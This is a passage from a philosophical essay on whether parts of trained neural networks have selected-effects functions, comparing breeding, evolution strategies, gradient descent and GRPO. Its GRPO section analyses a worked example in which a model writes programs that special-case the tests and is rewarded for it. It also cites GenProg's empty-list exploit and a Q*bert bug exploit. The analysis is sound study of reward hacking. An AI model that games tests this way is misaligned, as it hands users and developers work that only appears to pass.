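A defender can answer by adding intermediate algorithms. Suppose the next parent is a weighted average of the variants, where a variant with reward R gets a weight proportional to e^(R/T). In the toy search, with T at 0.01, practically all the weight goes to the best variant and the next parent is (0.1, 0). With T at 0.1, the next parent is about (0.088, 0.012). With T at 1, it is about (0.020, 0.010), which lies in the direction of the gradient. An engineer could change T in steps so small that no two neighbouring settings gave noticeably different results.

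There are also intermediate cases between trying variants and calculating slopes. A controller with 1,000 parameters could be trained by any of 1,001 programs. The first measures all 1,000 slopes by running pairs of variants, the second measures 999 and calculates the remaining one by backpropagation, and so on until the last program calculates all of them. If the perturbations that produce the variants are small, all the programs take practically the same steps.

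With these additions the argument becomes a *sorites*. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but if that were always true, a single grain would be a heap. Reasoning of this form can't be trusted, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. It also works just as well in reverse. If gradient descent gives its products no functions, and a small difference can't add functions, then breeding gives its products none either. The argument can also continue past gradient descent. A noisy search follows the same equation as the marble in the oiled bowl, so a few more small steps would give the marble a function.

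The argument therefore proves nothing about gradient descent, though its failure doesn't show that trained controllers lack functions. It does give anyone who draws a line a reason to say where it falls or to accept borderline cases.

Across the series of 1,001 programs, the change can look gradual even though it is abrupt for each parameter. One program measures a given parameter's slope, and the next calculates it. If a function requires trials, and the steadying cluster consists of one connection, the cluster loses its function at an exact point in the series. If the cluster has twelve connections, then in eleven programs trials shaped some of them and calculation shaped the others, and there may be no definite answer to whether the cluster as a whole has a function. On the view that a function requires copying, functions ended before this series began, when variants stopped having offspring.

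### Davidson's Swampman

The main reply to the argument from small steps is that selected-effects functions depend on causal history, so two algorithms that take the same steps could differ in whether what they produce has functions.

Philosophers usually test this idea on a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body is reduced to its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognize Davidson's friends, since it had never met them, or mean anything by the sounds it made.

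Millikan's accidental duplicate appeared three years before Davidson's Swampman. Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* that Davidson was troubled by Swampman's lack of a personal past, in which he would have learned words and met people, while she was troubled by the lack of an evolutionary past. Nothing in Swampman's head is an adaptation for thinking, so thinking is no more the function of his brain than anything else it would be good for, such as making soup, and nothing determines whether he is using it correctly.

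Millikan accepts this because, on her account, a *real kind* is a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that examining some of them is a reliable way to learn about the others. Humans are alike because their genes are copies from a common pool and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Swampman is like Davidson because the two have the same inner structure, but nothing comparable connects him to humans in general. Similarity alone can't connect him to them, because a chain of possible swamp creatures, each differing from the last by a molecule, would lead from Swampman to elephants, and from elephants to the Eiffel Tower. So she also thinks that a series of small differences doesn't show which things belong together.

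Many philosophers find the verdict on Swampman hard to accept. *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau, 2022) discusses the problem for *teleosemantics*, the theory that what a mental state represents depends on functions. Many defenders of the theory now also count histories of cultural selection and of selection among nerve cells, but they still have to explain why a creature's past should matter at all to what it represents today. *What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond, 2023) questions the common defence that Swampman isn't real or even realistic, and so can't teach us anything about a scientific kind.

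That defence doesn't work for search algorithms, because duplicates with different histories are easy to make. In the toy search, a program that ran four variants and a program that ran none both moved to (0.1, 0.05). The toy reward is quadratic, so comparing two variants on opposite sides of the parent gives the reward's exact slope at the parent. Both programs therefore moved next to (0.195, 0.0975) and continued through the same parents to the same controller.

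If history can distinguish Davidson from Swampman, it can also distinguish these two controllers, but the Swampman case gives no reason to think that it does. Swampman has no relevant history and resembles Davidson by luck. The controller trained by gradient descent has a long history of errors that changed it, and it resembles the other controller because both programs were responding to the same slope. The two controllers may well belong to the same real kind by Millikan's own test, since they are alike for a good reason. A controller trained on a real floor would also have the kind of past that Davidson found missing in Swampman, because it would have dealt with the lurches it now corrects.

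So anyone who denies that the second controller has functions needs to name something specific that its history lacks. The two obvious candidates are random changes to the controller and rivals that were actually run.

### Changes that have a direction

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models represent the world, and describe training as a form of artificial selection in which weight settings that reduce the error are more likely to be retained, much as useful traits are. The "crucial disanalogy" they identify is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights towards lower loss. They think this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of the difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

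This reason is too weak, because a process can have a goal without selection. An engineer who sees the robot lurch and bolts on a stabilizer also has a goal, and the stabilizer has a function because the engineer intended one. Under the selected-effects theory, a part's function must be a past effect that explains why the part is there.

Selective breeding seems to offer a better reply, but it shows only that functions can come from directed selection, not that they can come from directed variation. Breeders have always steered evolution towards their own goals, and a greyhound's long legs are still for running. But breeders steer by choosing which dogs have puppies, and the mutations that lengthen a dog's legs arise whether or not the breeder wants them. When biologists call mutation random, they mean that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful, even though some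 mutations are more likely than others.

We can test directed variation by adding it gradually to keep-if-better search. Normally, about half of all very small mutations improve the score, and the acceptance test rejects the rest. If the program biases the mutations so that 90% are improvements, the test still rejects the other 10%. Each accepted change is still kept because it raised the score, so it can still have a function.

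If every mutation is an improvement, the acceptance test never rejects anything, and an engineer could delete it without affecting the search. The test then no longer explains why the controller is full of useful changes. The explanation must be whatever biases the mutations toward improvement.

The tilt might be luck, for example if a faulty random-number generator happens to push every parameter the right way. Nothing the controller did would then explain its useful parts, which would be as accidental as those of the random network that played Frostbite so well. But the tilt might also come from the controller's own performance, for example if the program records which way the robot fell and tilts the next mutation to correct it. The robot's past behaviour would still shape the controller, but at an earlier point in the procedure.

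Directed change doesn't by itself rule out functions. Whether it does depends on where the direction comes from, and in gradient descent it comes from errors that the current network made. Goldstein and Levinstein may be right that the disanalogy doesn't matter, but only if those errors can explain a network's traits the way competing variants explain traits in breeding.

### Rivals that never ran

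A gradient is usually described as information about alternatives, such as that the error would be slightly lower if a particular number were slightly higher. Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe training this way in *Making AI Intelligible*. In their story about a credit-scoring network, the program makes small changes to the weights and checks whether they "would have made the score lower or higher", which typically means solving a set of equations. Checking could mean running an altered network to see how it performs, or calculating something about a network that never exists.

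A simple argument for requiring real trials is that an effect can't explain anything unless it occurred, and a controller that never ran never steadied a robot or let one fall. Predictions from a gradient can also be badly wrong about the network that the program moves to. In the earlier example of a connection between a sensor and a motor, the loss was 1 at a strength of 1, and the slope was −4. Following that slope to the next strength, 1.4, gives a loss of −0.6, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss was 0.04. The slope is accurate only for networks vanishingly close to the current one, and the program doesn't run those networks.

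Yet the program never actually consults an alternative. It changed the connection by

0.1 × 2 × shortfall × sensor reading = 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 0.4

Here 0.1 is the learning rate, and the 2 after it comes from squaring the error. The actual sensor reading was 2, and the motor's actual response fell short by 1. In a larger network, the calculation also uses the strengths of the connections between this one and the output, which are also facts about the current network. The program multiplies numbers recorded from a single run that took place, and "the error would have been lower" is our interpretation of the product.

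This answers the objection that gradient descent depends on events that never happened. It doesn't show that the connection became stronger because of anything it did. In that run the connection did too little, the response fell short, and the program strengthened the connection for that reason, whereas natural selection spreads traits that succeeded. The contrast is clearest when the connection starts at zero and so has no effect on the response.

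| | Paired perturbations | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths that ran | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0 |
| Motor's response (3 is correct) | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0 |
| Loss | 7.84 and 10.24 | 9 |
| Slope | −12 | −12 |
| New strength | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The program that runs variants strengthened the connection only after a weak version had moved the motor in the right direction and done better than its opposite. Gradient descent raised the connection from 0 to 1.2 before any signal had passed through it, so the connection had no past effects that could explain the increase. At that point, it was like a useful new mutation, which has no function yet.

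This difference in history favours people who think that functions require trials, but it affects only the first step. On the next run the connection sends a signal of 2.4, which leaves a shortfall of 0.6, and the program raises the connection's strength to 1.44. The strength soon settles near 1.5, where the connection corrects the lurch with almost no error.

What the connection does on these later runs strongly affects its later updates. Suppose someone reverses the motor's wiring just after the first step. The connection, still at 1.2, now drives the motor to −2.4 when the correct response is 3, and the next update changes the connection's strength to −0.96. So with the original wiring, the connection kept its positive strength because it moved the motor the right way. The theory bases functions on effects that explain why a trait exists *or* persists, so an effect that explains only persistence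 could be enough.

This counts as selection on the retention view. People who require a population will say that it doesn't, because there was no weaker connection alongside this one for it to replace.

Those who hold that functions require variants that were actually tried also have to consider simulators. Lehman and colleagues evolved controllers for a simulated walking humanoid. The controllers really ran, but a program calculated how the body would move in response, and no physical body ever fell. If functions require physical falls, the evolved controllers have no functions. Anyone who accepts calculated falls instead has to explain why a calculated gradient is not also enough.

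The best explanation is that each simulated controller had particular parts that worked step by step during the simulation, whereas a gradient isn't the performance of any controller. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the main criterion whether a part was working when the results were produced. The current network's parts meet that criterion in every run of gradient descent.

### What the Price equation adds

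Evolutionary biologists have an equation that applies both to breeding and, with some adjustment, to gradient descent. George Price published it in 1970 as a way of dividing up the change in a population's average. It can be written as

change in average trait = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E(wδ)/w̄

where z is an individual's trait value, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and δ is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Cov stands for covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E stands for an average.

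Suppose two controllers have steadying connections with strengths of 1 and 3, so the average is 2. The first leaves one perfect copy and the second leaves three, making the new average (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4, or 2.5. The rise of 0.5 is the first term of the Price equation, which is positive because the stronger connection went with more copies. If copying also weakened every connection by 0.1, the second term would be −0.1 and the average would rise by only 0.4. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains that the first term expresses natural selection abstractly and the second covers everything else, including changes during transmission.

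Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this equation to bring natural selection and learning algorithms under one formula. He starts by splitting the covariance into two factors. In the example, relative success rises by 0.5 for each unit of strength, and the variance in strength is 1, so the product is 0.5. The first factor is a slope and the second measures how much the candidates differ. His general formula is

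Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The *force* f is the slope of performance. The *metric* M determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The *bias* b includes momentum, and ξ is random noise. In a population, M is the variance. As the candidates become more alike, the slope across the population turns into the ordinary gradient, and the formula describes changes to a single network.

Frank places algorithms on a spectrum from population-based to local. Evolution strategies are near the population end because they have to test different parameter settings to find out how well each performs. Gradient descent is at the local end because it works from a single point. The two behave so similarly because both multiply a slope by a factor that sets the scale of movement.

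But if we apply Price's original equation to gradient descent and treat the network as the whole population, the first term, the covariance, is zero because a population of one has no variance. In the toy search, the entire move from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.05) then falls under the second term, along with copying errors. Frank's formula assigns the move to the force because it uses the learning rate in place of the variance. This is mathematically legitimate, but it replaces a measure of how much actual candidates differed with a number that an engineer chose. The disagreement is over whether this matters for a theory of function.

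Frank describes the formula as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis or a discovery about causes. It also covers Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a mathematical function to find its highest or lowest point, and Langevin dynamics, the kind of noisy drift that carries the marble down the bowl. Fitting the formula therefore can't be enough to create selected-effects functions.

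Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, show that the Price equation doesn't settle questions about causes even in ordinary biology. It is true by definition, and nobody can fill in its right-hand side until the change has happened. The equation divides the change into parts, but working out how much of it selection produced takes assumptions about which factors affect which. With such assumptions, breeders can predict how far a trait will shift before they start selecting. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects to the way Okasha and Otsuka use counterfactuals, and argues that the equation's partial derivatives give a better causal account.

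In the bred robots, the motor's humming comes along with its steadying, so the covariance is positive for both. The equation therefore can't be used to distinguish a function from an effect that merely accompanies it, even within a single genetic algorithm, so it can't be used to determine whether gradient descent creates functions.

With algorithms, though, we don't have to guess at the causes, because they are written in the code. In both breeding and gradient descent, what a part does affects what later happens to it, but only breeding produces this effect by comparing the part's controller with other controllers.

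Backpropagation works backwards along the connections that lead to the error. The motor's hum doesn't affect the error, so it contributes nothing to the slope. The motor may still end up humming, because the same numbers affect both the hum and the stride, but the program changed those numbers only because of their effect on the stride. In breeding, useless numbers can be passed on alongside useful ones. It is therefore often clearer which effect shaped a trained part than which effect shaped a bred one, so the case against giving the trained part a function has to rest on the lack of rival variants.

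## What is selected: whole networks, sampled behaviours or single weights

In one common kind of training by gradient descent, a single network produces competing answers, and the program makes the ones that earn the most reward more likely. Those answers can have a history of trial and success even though gradient descent doesn't run rival networks. Whether selection took place may therefore depend on whether we look at whole networks, their behaviours, or their individual parameters, usually called *weights*.

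### Supplied answers and sampled answers

In *supervised* training, the program gives the network an input together with the correct output and makes that output more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the network produces an output of its own and the program adjusts it according to the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) covers both with one formula. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the network gives answer y to question x. Slightly simplified, each step is

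θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction that makes y more likely. The number A, often called the *advantage*, sets how far the weights move and whether y becomes more or less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, people choose y, and A is always 1. In *policy-gradient* training, the network samples y according to its current probabilities, and A depends on the reward y received.

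Suppose a network gives one answer with 90% probability, a second with 9.9%, and a third, which is correct, with 0.1%. It has never given the third. Supervised training strengthens the third answer at once, and does so more strongly the less likely the answer was. A policy-gradient program that samples eight answers will sample the third less than 1% of the time. Until it samples the third, it can raise that answer's probability only slightly, by making the other two less likely.

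During most supervised training, the network doesn't give answers, because the program only reads off the probabilities and corrects them. The network therefore has no past successes at giving the right answer that could explain why it first came to give it, whereas a behaviour that policy-gradient training strengthened usually does have past successes. Parts inside the supervised network might still have functions, because they ran during training and affected the error.

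### Levers and language models

Philosophers accepted a process much like policy-gradient training as a source of functions long before anyone used such training on language models. Suppose a rat in a cage can run, jump or pull a lever, and it learns to pull the lever more often because only the lever brings food. Garson lists Millikan (in 1984) and Papineau (in 1987) among those who hold that such trial-and-error learning creates new functions. On this view, the function of pulling the lever is to get food, even though no ancestor of the rat ever saw a lever.

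Millikan and Garson need not agree on why the rat keeps pulling the lever. Millikan thinks it copies later pulls from earlier ones. Garson suspects that nothing is copied, and that a tendency to pull the lever outlasts the tendencies to run and jump.

A habit of answering in a certain way can have a function on both the copying view and the population view, even if the network as a whole has neither a parent nor a rival. Sampled answers pass Millikan's test for copying, because if a different answer had been rewarded, the program would have made that answer more likely, and later answers would have resembled it instead. The answers also compete, because their probabilities must add up to one, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely.

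Failed answers also shape later ones, by making the network less likely to produce similar ones, just as the worse variants in an evolution strategy shape later networks. But after a successful answer, the model may write almost the same program the next time it gets the question, whereas no later network in an evolution strategy is a near-copy of one particular variant.

In an early result on a language model for mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer to a question correct more often. It did not increase the share of questions for which at least one of many sampled answers was correct. The training had mostly increased the frequency of correct answers that the model could already produce, as one would expect from selection among existing behaviours.

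### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that supervised and reinforcement learning both give functions to features of a network, but that only reinforcement learning gives the whole system goals. His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Training gave it internal patterns that correlate with particular kinds of picture, perhaps including one for pandas. The weights linking that pattern to the label "panda" tended to last because the pattern correlated with pandas. This would make AlexNet an agent under the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Butlin thinks that standard for agency is too low, since a heart also has a function without pursuing anything.

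He finds two differences in the feedback. Each of AlexNet's training pictures came with its correct label, and the label AlexNet chose had no effect on which picture came next. The Atari-playing network DQN received only the game score, and its moves changed what appeared on the screen. DQN could therefore learn to make a move that earned nothing at the time but led to points later. It did so by correcting its estimate of each move's value by

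reward + γ × (value of the best next move) − (current estimate)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that going through a door earns nothing, but the next move is worth 10. With γ at 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0, the correction for going through the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Credit for the points has passed back to the move that made them possible.

Butlin denies that a network's present behaviour determines whether it has goals. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move DQN makes. The copy would play just as well, but in his view it would have no goals, because later rewards explain only why its training examples were as they were. He treats this deliberate copy much as Millikan treats the accidental duplicate.

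Butlin's account has less obvious implications for a language model that answers one question and gets one score, because they depend on what counts as an output. He denies goals to systems that only learn which of several slot machines pays best, because playing a machine doesn't change the situation. The model is in the same position if its whole answer is a single output. But it writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Since the score comes at the end, training can favour an early token for what it makes possible later. The model therefore meets Butlin's condition if each token counts as an output.

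His claim about functions in supervised networks is easier to dispute. He follows Shea in holding that learning from feedback is enough to produce functions, but people who think functions require selection among rivals will disagree. They can accept his claim about DQN's moves, because DQN tried alternatives to them, and still deny that AlexNet's panda pattern has a function of its own.

### Two passes out of eight

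*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of policy-gradient training that compares several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a coding task, and an automatic checker runs each one on a set of tests. Two programs pass and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. Both successful programs *special-case* the tests. They recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without working anything out. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, so the advantages are

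passing programs: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
failing programs: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The training code moves the model towards the two programs that special-case the tests and away from the other six, even if one of those was a real attempt at the task with a small mistake in it. Special-casing caused the two programs to pass, and passing caused the reinforcement. If the model keeps the habit of special-casing for this reason, the habit has the function of passing the tests but not of solving the task, because it never did that.

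How strongly the habit grows depends on what the other answers did. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with pass-or-fail rewards, one question's contribution to the update is

standard deviation × (average direction of the passing answers − average direction of the failing ones)

If only one program had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had passed, or none, the standard deviation would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from that question. Using the recorded difficulty of about 215,000 mathematical problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that in 44% of groups of eight, all the answers would be right or all would be wrong.

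Once special-casing has taken over completely, training no longer strengthens it but can still maintain it. If one program in eight doesn't special-case and fails, it gets −2.65, which pushes the model back towards special-casing, much as selection removes harmful mutations from a well-adapted population.

The exact normalization matters less here than it did for evolution strategies. One variant of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages +0.75 and −0.25. For this question, that changes the size of the update but not its direction, so an engineer can't give the habit a function or take it away by choosing between the two settings.

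GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it can also reinforce hitchhikers, which are features that appear in passing answers without helping them pass. Suppose both passing programs and three of the failing ones begin with a long comment. The advantages of these five programs add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73, so this update favours comments. If comments make no difference to passing, such effects tend to cancel over many questions, while training continues to favour special-casing. An engineer can tell the two apart by deleting the comment or the special-casing and running the tests again. *DeepSeekMath* reports that scoring each step of the model's reasoning separately, which assigns credit to smaller parts of the answer, worked better than scoring only the final answer.

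### The same kind of trick in evolutionary searches

Tricks of this sort, usually called *exploits*, are much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by breeding altered versions of it. The more tests a version passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. Researchers gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

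In GenProg, the program belongs to a lineage. The eight programs in the GRPO example leave no such descendants, and only the model's tendency to write programs like them lasts. If GenProg versions that returned an empty list had offspring because they passed the tests, then on both the copying view and the population view, returning an empty list acquired the function of passing the tests. If the search stopped at the first such version, returning an empty list would have a function by Garson's definition but not by Kingsbury's conditions, like any change accepted on the last trial.

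In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found an exploit using an older form of evolution strategy. In each round their program scored 798 variants of a game-playing network, picked the best 50, and made the next parent a weighted average of those. By their formula, the best variant supplied about 8% of the average and the fiftieth almost nothing. The other 748 contributed nothing, whereas a modern evolution strategy would have used the worst of them with their signs reversed. Calling the successful variants joint parents is therefore much more natural here.

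One of three long training runs on the arcade game Q*bert produced a network that exploited a bug to get enormous scores. The researchers tested this network 30 times from slightly different starting positions. It scored low in 22 games but averaged 263,242 points overall, so its scores in the other eight must have averaged nearly a million. The networks from the other two runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

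If variants got into the top 50 by triggering the bug, triggering it became a function of whatever parts of the network were responsible. Failing in 22 of 30 games doesn't rule this out, but it makes luck a serious alternative. Each variant played only one game per round, and the final network might have come across the bug independently of earlier variants that did. Only a record of the rounds could show whether triggering the bug had repeatedly helped variants into the top 50 or was new when training ended.

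### When the designers wanted something else

The people who ran GenProg wanted a program that sorts. The empty list fails by that standard but succeeds completely by the standard of its own selection history. In 2022, Harriet Fagerberg raised a biological version of this conflict as an objection to Garson's theory. Antibodies evolved to attack foreign particles. Within one body, those that bind to something multiply, and occasionally an antibody multiplies because it binds to the body's own tissue. On Garson's theory, attacking healthy tissue is then that antibody's function, but by the standard set by evolution it is a malfunction. Fagerberg saw this as a reason to prefer the traditional theory.

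In reply, Garson accepts that functions can conflict and thinks this is a fruitful result. Similarly, a theory of how people form beliefs isn't refuted if it allows someone to hold contradictory beliefs. He also argues that the traditional theory has the same problem, because natural selection can act at several levels. Among water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups works against it.

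GenProg supports the second reply. It breeds programs, so the unwanted behaviour counts as a function under the traditional theory as well as under Garson's. Keeping the copying requirement therefore doesn't rule out functions that conflict with the designers' intentions.

Much of the apparent contradiction disappears if we specify which thing has which function. In the coding example, the habit of special-casing has the function of passing the tests, while the model as a whole has the purpose its engineers gave it, to write working programs. The habit can therefore perform its function while the model fails at its purpose. The conflict is sharper if the habit also has a derived function from the training code, as the part that shakes the distance sensor might, because the same habit then performs one of its functions and fails at the other.

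Fagerberg's worry still applies to anyone who hopes to use "malfunction" as a guide to repairs. If damage to the model removed its ability to special-case tests, the parts responsible for that ability would be malfunctioning, yet the engineers would welcome the change. They have to appeal to their own purposes to say what is wrong with an exploit. The selection history is useful to them because it identifies the exploit's cause. If they remove the habit without changing the tests, further training can build it again.

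### One weight among seven billion

An evolution strategy scores whole networks, so every change in a variant shares the credit or blame for that variant's result. Dailey and colleagues, whose parents improved even when every variant was worse, worked out how much of one update is useful. In the simplest version of their model, the reward near the parent is a tilted plane, so only the uphill part of each perturbation affects the score, and the sideways part is noise. After weighting by z-scores and averaging over N variants, the typical sizes of the two parts for a network with d weights are

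uphill: α
sideways: α√((d − 1)/N)

The sideways part is larger by a factor of √((d − 1)/N). For seven billion weights and 30 variants, that is about 15,000.

If we assume for simplicity that the uphill direction involves all the weights equally, then at the learning rate Dailey and colleagues used, 0.0005, one round changes a typical weight by about 0.00009 at random and by about 0.000000006 usefully. The weight therefore has about a 50.003% chance of moving in the useful direction. Even if the slope stayed the same for 500 rounds, the random part of the weight's total change would be nearly 700 times the useful part.

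Nearly all of the change in any one weight is therefore hitchhiking. The weight moved in the direction a variant had changed it because something else in that variant was useful, or in the opposite direction because something else was harmful. A particular connection almost never grew stronger because it steadied the robot.

Yet the network as a whole did move in a useful direction. The sideways movement is enormous in total, but it is spread over seven billion independent directions. Along any one of them it is typically α/√30, less than a fifth of the movement uphill. Similarly, if everyone in a huge crowd staggers about at random with a very slight lean to the north, the crowd's average position shows the lean even though no single path does. In an evolution strategy, selection can favour a particular combination of changes across the network without favouring any of the single changes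 that make it up.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured this kind of drift in a language model with about four billion weights. After training on Countdown, the arithmetic task, an evolution strategy reached an accuracy of 75.1% and GRPO 74.5%. But the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far, a distance of 87.3 against 1.0. A purely random walk of 100 rounds with the same settings would cover

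α√(dT/N) = 0.00075 × √(4,000,000,000 × 100/30) ≈ 87

so random movement accounts for practically the whole distance.

Hitchhiking changes can harm performance on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn and then gave it MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the model trained with the evolution strategy improved and the one trained with GRPO got slightly worse. On average, the evolution strategy also changed the model's answers on other tasks more than twice as much as GRPO did, relative to each method's effect on the task being trained, but this varied greatly from run to run. The evidence for random drift is stronger than the evidence that it does damage.

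### Separate credit for every weight

Backpropagation calculates a separate slope for each weight, so plain gradient descent doesn't change a weight that can't affect the output. An evolution strategy changes that weight at random in every round. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, GRPO, which uses backpropagation, left about 88% of the weights within 0.00001 of their original values, while the evolution strategy left fewer than 4% within that range. Part of this contrast comes from GRPO's smaller steps. If its total change on the first task had been spread evenly over all the weights, each would have moved by only about 0.000016, not far above the 0.00001 cutoff. But the difference in how the two methods assign credit doesn't depend on the cutoff.

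If changing a weight because of its effect counts as selection at all, gradient descent is far better than trials of whole networks at separating selection for a single weight's effect from selection of whatever comes with it.

The slope is also a single number that adds up all of a weight's effects on the error, given the current values of the other weights. If one weight helps both to steady the robot and to turn it, the slope doesn't show how much of the change was due to each effect. A single weight seldom does anything that can be described on its own, so it makes more sense to attribute steadying to the cluster than to divide it among the weights.

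Policy-gradient training combines the precision of backpropagation with a much cruder way of assigning credit. It rewards a whole answer, then uses backpropagation to trace that answer to the weights that produced it. When the passing programs contain a useless comment, backpropagation finds the weights that made the comment likely as accurately as those that made the special-casing likely, and training strengthens both. To find out which behaviour led to the reward, an engineer has to remove one of them and test the answer again, as a breeder would.

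Separate slopes also can't distinguish between things that always occur together in the training data. If every photograph of a panda also shows bamboo, a part that responds to bamboo lowers the error as much as one that responds to pandas. The bamboo part isn't a hitchhiker, because it lowered the error by responding to bamboo. Training selected it for that response, even though the engineers wanted a panda detector.

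Finally, a weight that changed because of one effect usually has others. Hoy and colleagues moved the trained model further along the direction GRPO had found. Its scores on the two general tests fell more than when they moved it the same distance along the evolution strategy's direction or a random one. GRPO had changed the weights for their effect on the training tasks, and their effects on everything else were by-products.
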